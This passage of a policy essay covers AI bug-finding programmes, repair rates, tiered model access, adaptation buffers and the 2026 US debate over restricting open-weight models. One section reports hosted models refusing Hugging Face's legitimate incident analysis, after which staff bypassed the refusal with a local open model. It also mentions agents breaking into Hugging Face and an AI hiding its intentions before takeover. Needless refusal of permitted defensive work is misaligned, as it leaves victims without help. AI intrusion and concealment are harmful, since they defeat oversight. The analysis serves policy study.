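Many of those reports were only weeks old in May, so a low count was to be expected, but it was still low in the autumn. On 2 November, the dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026) showed 5,087 reported flaws across 680 projects, of which maintainers had patched 629, or about 12%. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, so by either count most of the flaws remain unpatched. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, and its researcher Patrick Garrity had already found a similar mismatch between the dashboard and the ledger in September.

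Some of the unfixed flaws may not matter much, and a volunteer who leaves a trivial one for later is making a sensible choice. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3% (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

Even so, the figures suggest that Commey's baseline is too optimistic about open-source software. If maintainers had had the average report for three months by 2 November, a 12% repair rate would mean that a repair takes almost two years on average, compared with five months in the baseline. Using that rate in the formula, with the baseline adversaries and a one-year window, cuts the chance that defenders finish first from 70% to 28%. Users would also still have to install each patch. Companies that fix their own code are much faster. Customers of Anthropic's security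 tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model that was already public.

The programme's other limit was its size. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in June, including power, water and health organisations. It also said that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need such tools. The members were well chosen, since for most of the new ones, a successful attack could affect over 100 million people.

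Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. A week later it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. In October, it merged Glasswing with a separate scheme for checking security professionals' identities, creating three tiers of access (Todd, in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). The window therefore turned into a system in which what people may do with an AI model depends on who they are, rather than giving way to open weights as in Commey's model.

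### When safeguards stop the defenders

Tiered access works only if defenders are in the right tier when they need help. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct what had happened and work out which credentials were affected. They first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the models refused because the records contained real attack material, which the safeguards treated as a request for help with hacking. The staff then finished the analysis by running the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own computers, which also kept sensitive evidence away from outside companies.

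GLM-5.2 was about a month old. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the model's developer released it on 13 June, the day after the American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. Defenders who lost a hosted model, or whose hosted model refused their requests, therefore had a fairly good substitute that nobody could withdraw.

One incident cannot show how often this happens. Hugging Face didn't name the providers, and nobody reported how long they would have taken to lift the block for a known victim. Hugging Face's business also depends on sharing open models. But it still recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards, and that defenders have a model they have already checked and can run themselves. Commey points out that such a model doesn't have to be public. A developer could give vetted organisations a private copy, or set up an emergency mode that lets identified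 responders past the safeguards and records what they do. Either would have helped Hugging Face without giving anything to opportunistic attackers. But somebody would have to approve each organisation before an attack, and the smallest ones would probably be the last to apply.

### Gold Eagle and adaptation buffers

The American government has tried to speed up the repair of software flaws. On 14 July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse run with private companies. It collects reports of flaws found with AI, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the government and to operators of critical infrastructure. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, welcomes Gold Eagle but says it is unclear from public information how it will help organisations that can't afford to fix the flaws it reports to them. Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank reports when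 it was announced, but the announcement gave no figures on repairs.

Sorting reports of flaws should save maintainers time, because many are poor or duplicates. But attackers now often use a flaw within a day of its becoming public, according to a tracker that Aspen Digital cites. Organisations take a median of 43 days to deal fully with flaws known to be under attack, up from 32. A clearinghouse that sends out more warnings would barely shorten that delay without more people to act on them. Aspen Digital thinks the government has put too much effort into restricting models, and wants it to supply defenders with AI tools, worked examples and training.

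The executive order behind Gold Eagle also asks developers to let the government examine powerful new models up to 30 days before release. That may be long enough to test a model, but it is too short to prepare defenses against it. In Commey's baseline, defenders with a 30-day head start would have their protection in place first only about 18% of the time.

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the period between a frontier developer first reaching a capability and that capability becoming cheap and widely available. She thinks that trying to stop the spread permanently would require intrusive control and probably fail, so societies should use the buffer to prepare.

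A defender-first window depends on one developer's decision about one model, whereas an adaptation buffer exists whenever others need time to catch up. People can use the buffer without having the model. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can improve its checks on customers as soon as it learns that AI has become better at biology. But the buffer is useful only if people know it has begun, so a laboratory that keeps a new capability secret for three months deprives everyone else of three months to prepare.

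The length of the buffer also has to match the work to be done. A few months may be enough for a browser company to fix its code or a DNA company to tighten its screening. Replacing hospitals' old systems or filtering the air in schools takes years, so that work has to start well before the dangerous model exists.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* suggests a way to decide which dangers justify restrictions in advance. Getting governments to act before anything has gone wrong takes a lot of political effort, so Alexander would save it for dangers where waiting for the first warning would be too late. He thinks a takeover by superintelligent AI is one of these, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He would not include criminals who hack with open models, since their early attacks would alert people. By the same reasoning, an engineered pathogen would justify early action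 if the first release could be catastrophic.

### The American debate over a ban

In the summer of 2026, the American government considered restricting open weights directly. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, officials who wanted action against Chinese models pressed their case again. The options included sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the developers, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* reports that the White House preferred to ban particular models.

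Besides misuse, the officials feared that American companies would come to depend on Chinese technology. They also accused Moonshot of building K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions for covert copying on that scale. The administration distinguished such copying from ordinary distillation, which it called a useful part of open development (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

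There were commercial interests on both sides of the argument. The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, wrote that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition", as quoted in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). On the other side, Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to these models through their cloud services.

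On 24 July, Nvidia, Palantir, Meta and other companies published an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would weaken competition and drive more users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about 'premature restrictions' of open-weight models*). OpenAI and Google signed within a day. By the following Tuesday the letter had 77 signatories, but Anthropic and Amazon had not signed (ComplexDiscovery, *Open Weights, Open Questions*).

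The government backed down, for the time being. Its framework for testing new models, finished in early August, states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). By 20 November the government still hadn't restricted Chinese models. Officials were discussing a milder measure, requiring American companies to disclose which Chinese models they use (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). By then the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, and even an American government website had used a Chinese model.

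A ban would have been a poor defence against misuse. In Commey's terms, it would have slowed law-abiding defenders but not adversaries, who could still have downloaded Kimi K3. It might have reduced dependence on China, which is a separate aim, but Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* casts doubt on even that benefit, since bans weaken the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation. Stopping covert distillation looks more promising for safety. If it slowed the next open model, it would lengthen the adaptation buffer while defenders kept using the current models.

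Two bills introduced in Congress in July would let the government order developers to restrict or shut down a model that threatens catastrophe. Such an order would work only on hosted models, so for open weights the government would have to act before publication. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for every model, wherever it comes from. The case of Kimi K3 shows that testing before publication is feasible but may leave little time to act. The British and American institutes published their test results on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. If they had found something alarming, neither government could have ordered Moonshot, which is based in Beijing, to delay the release.
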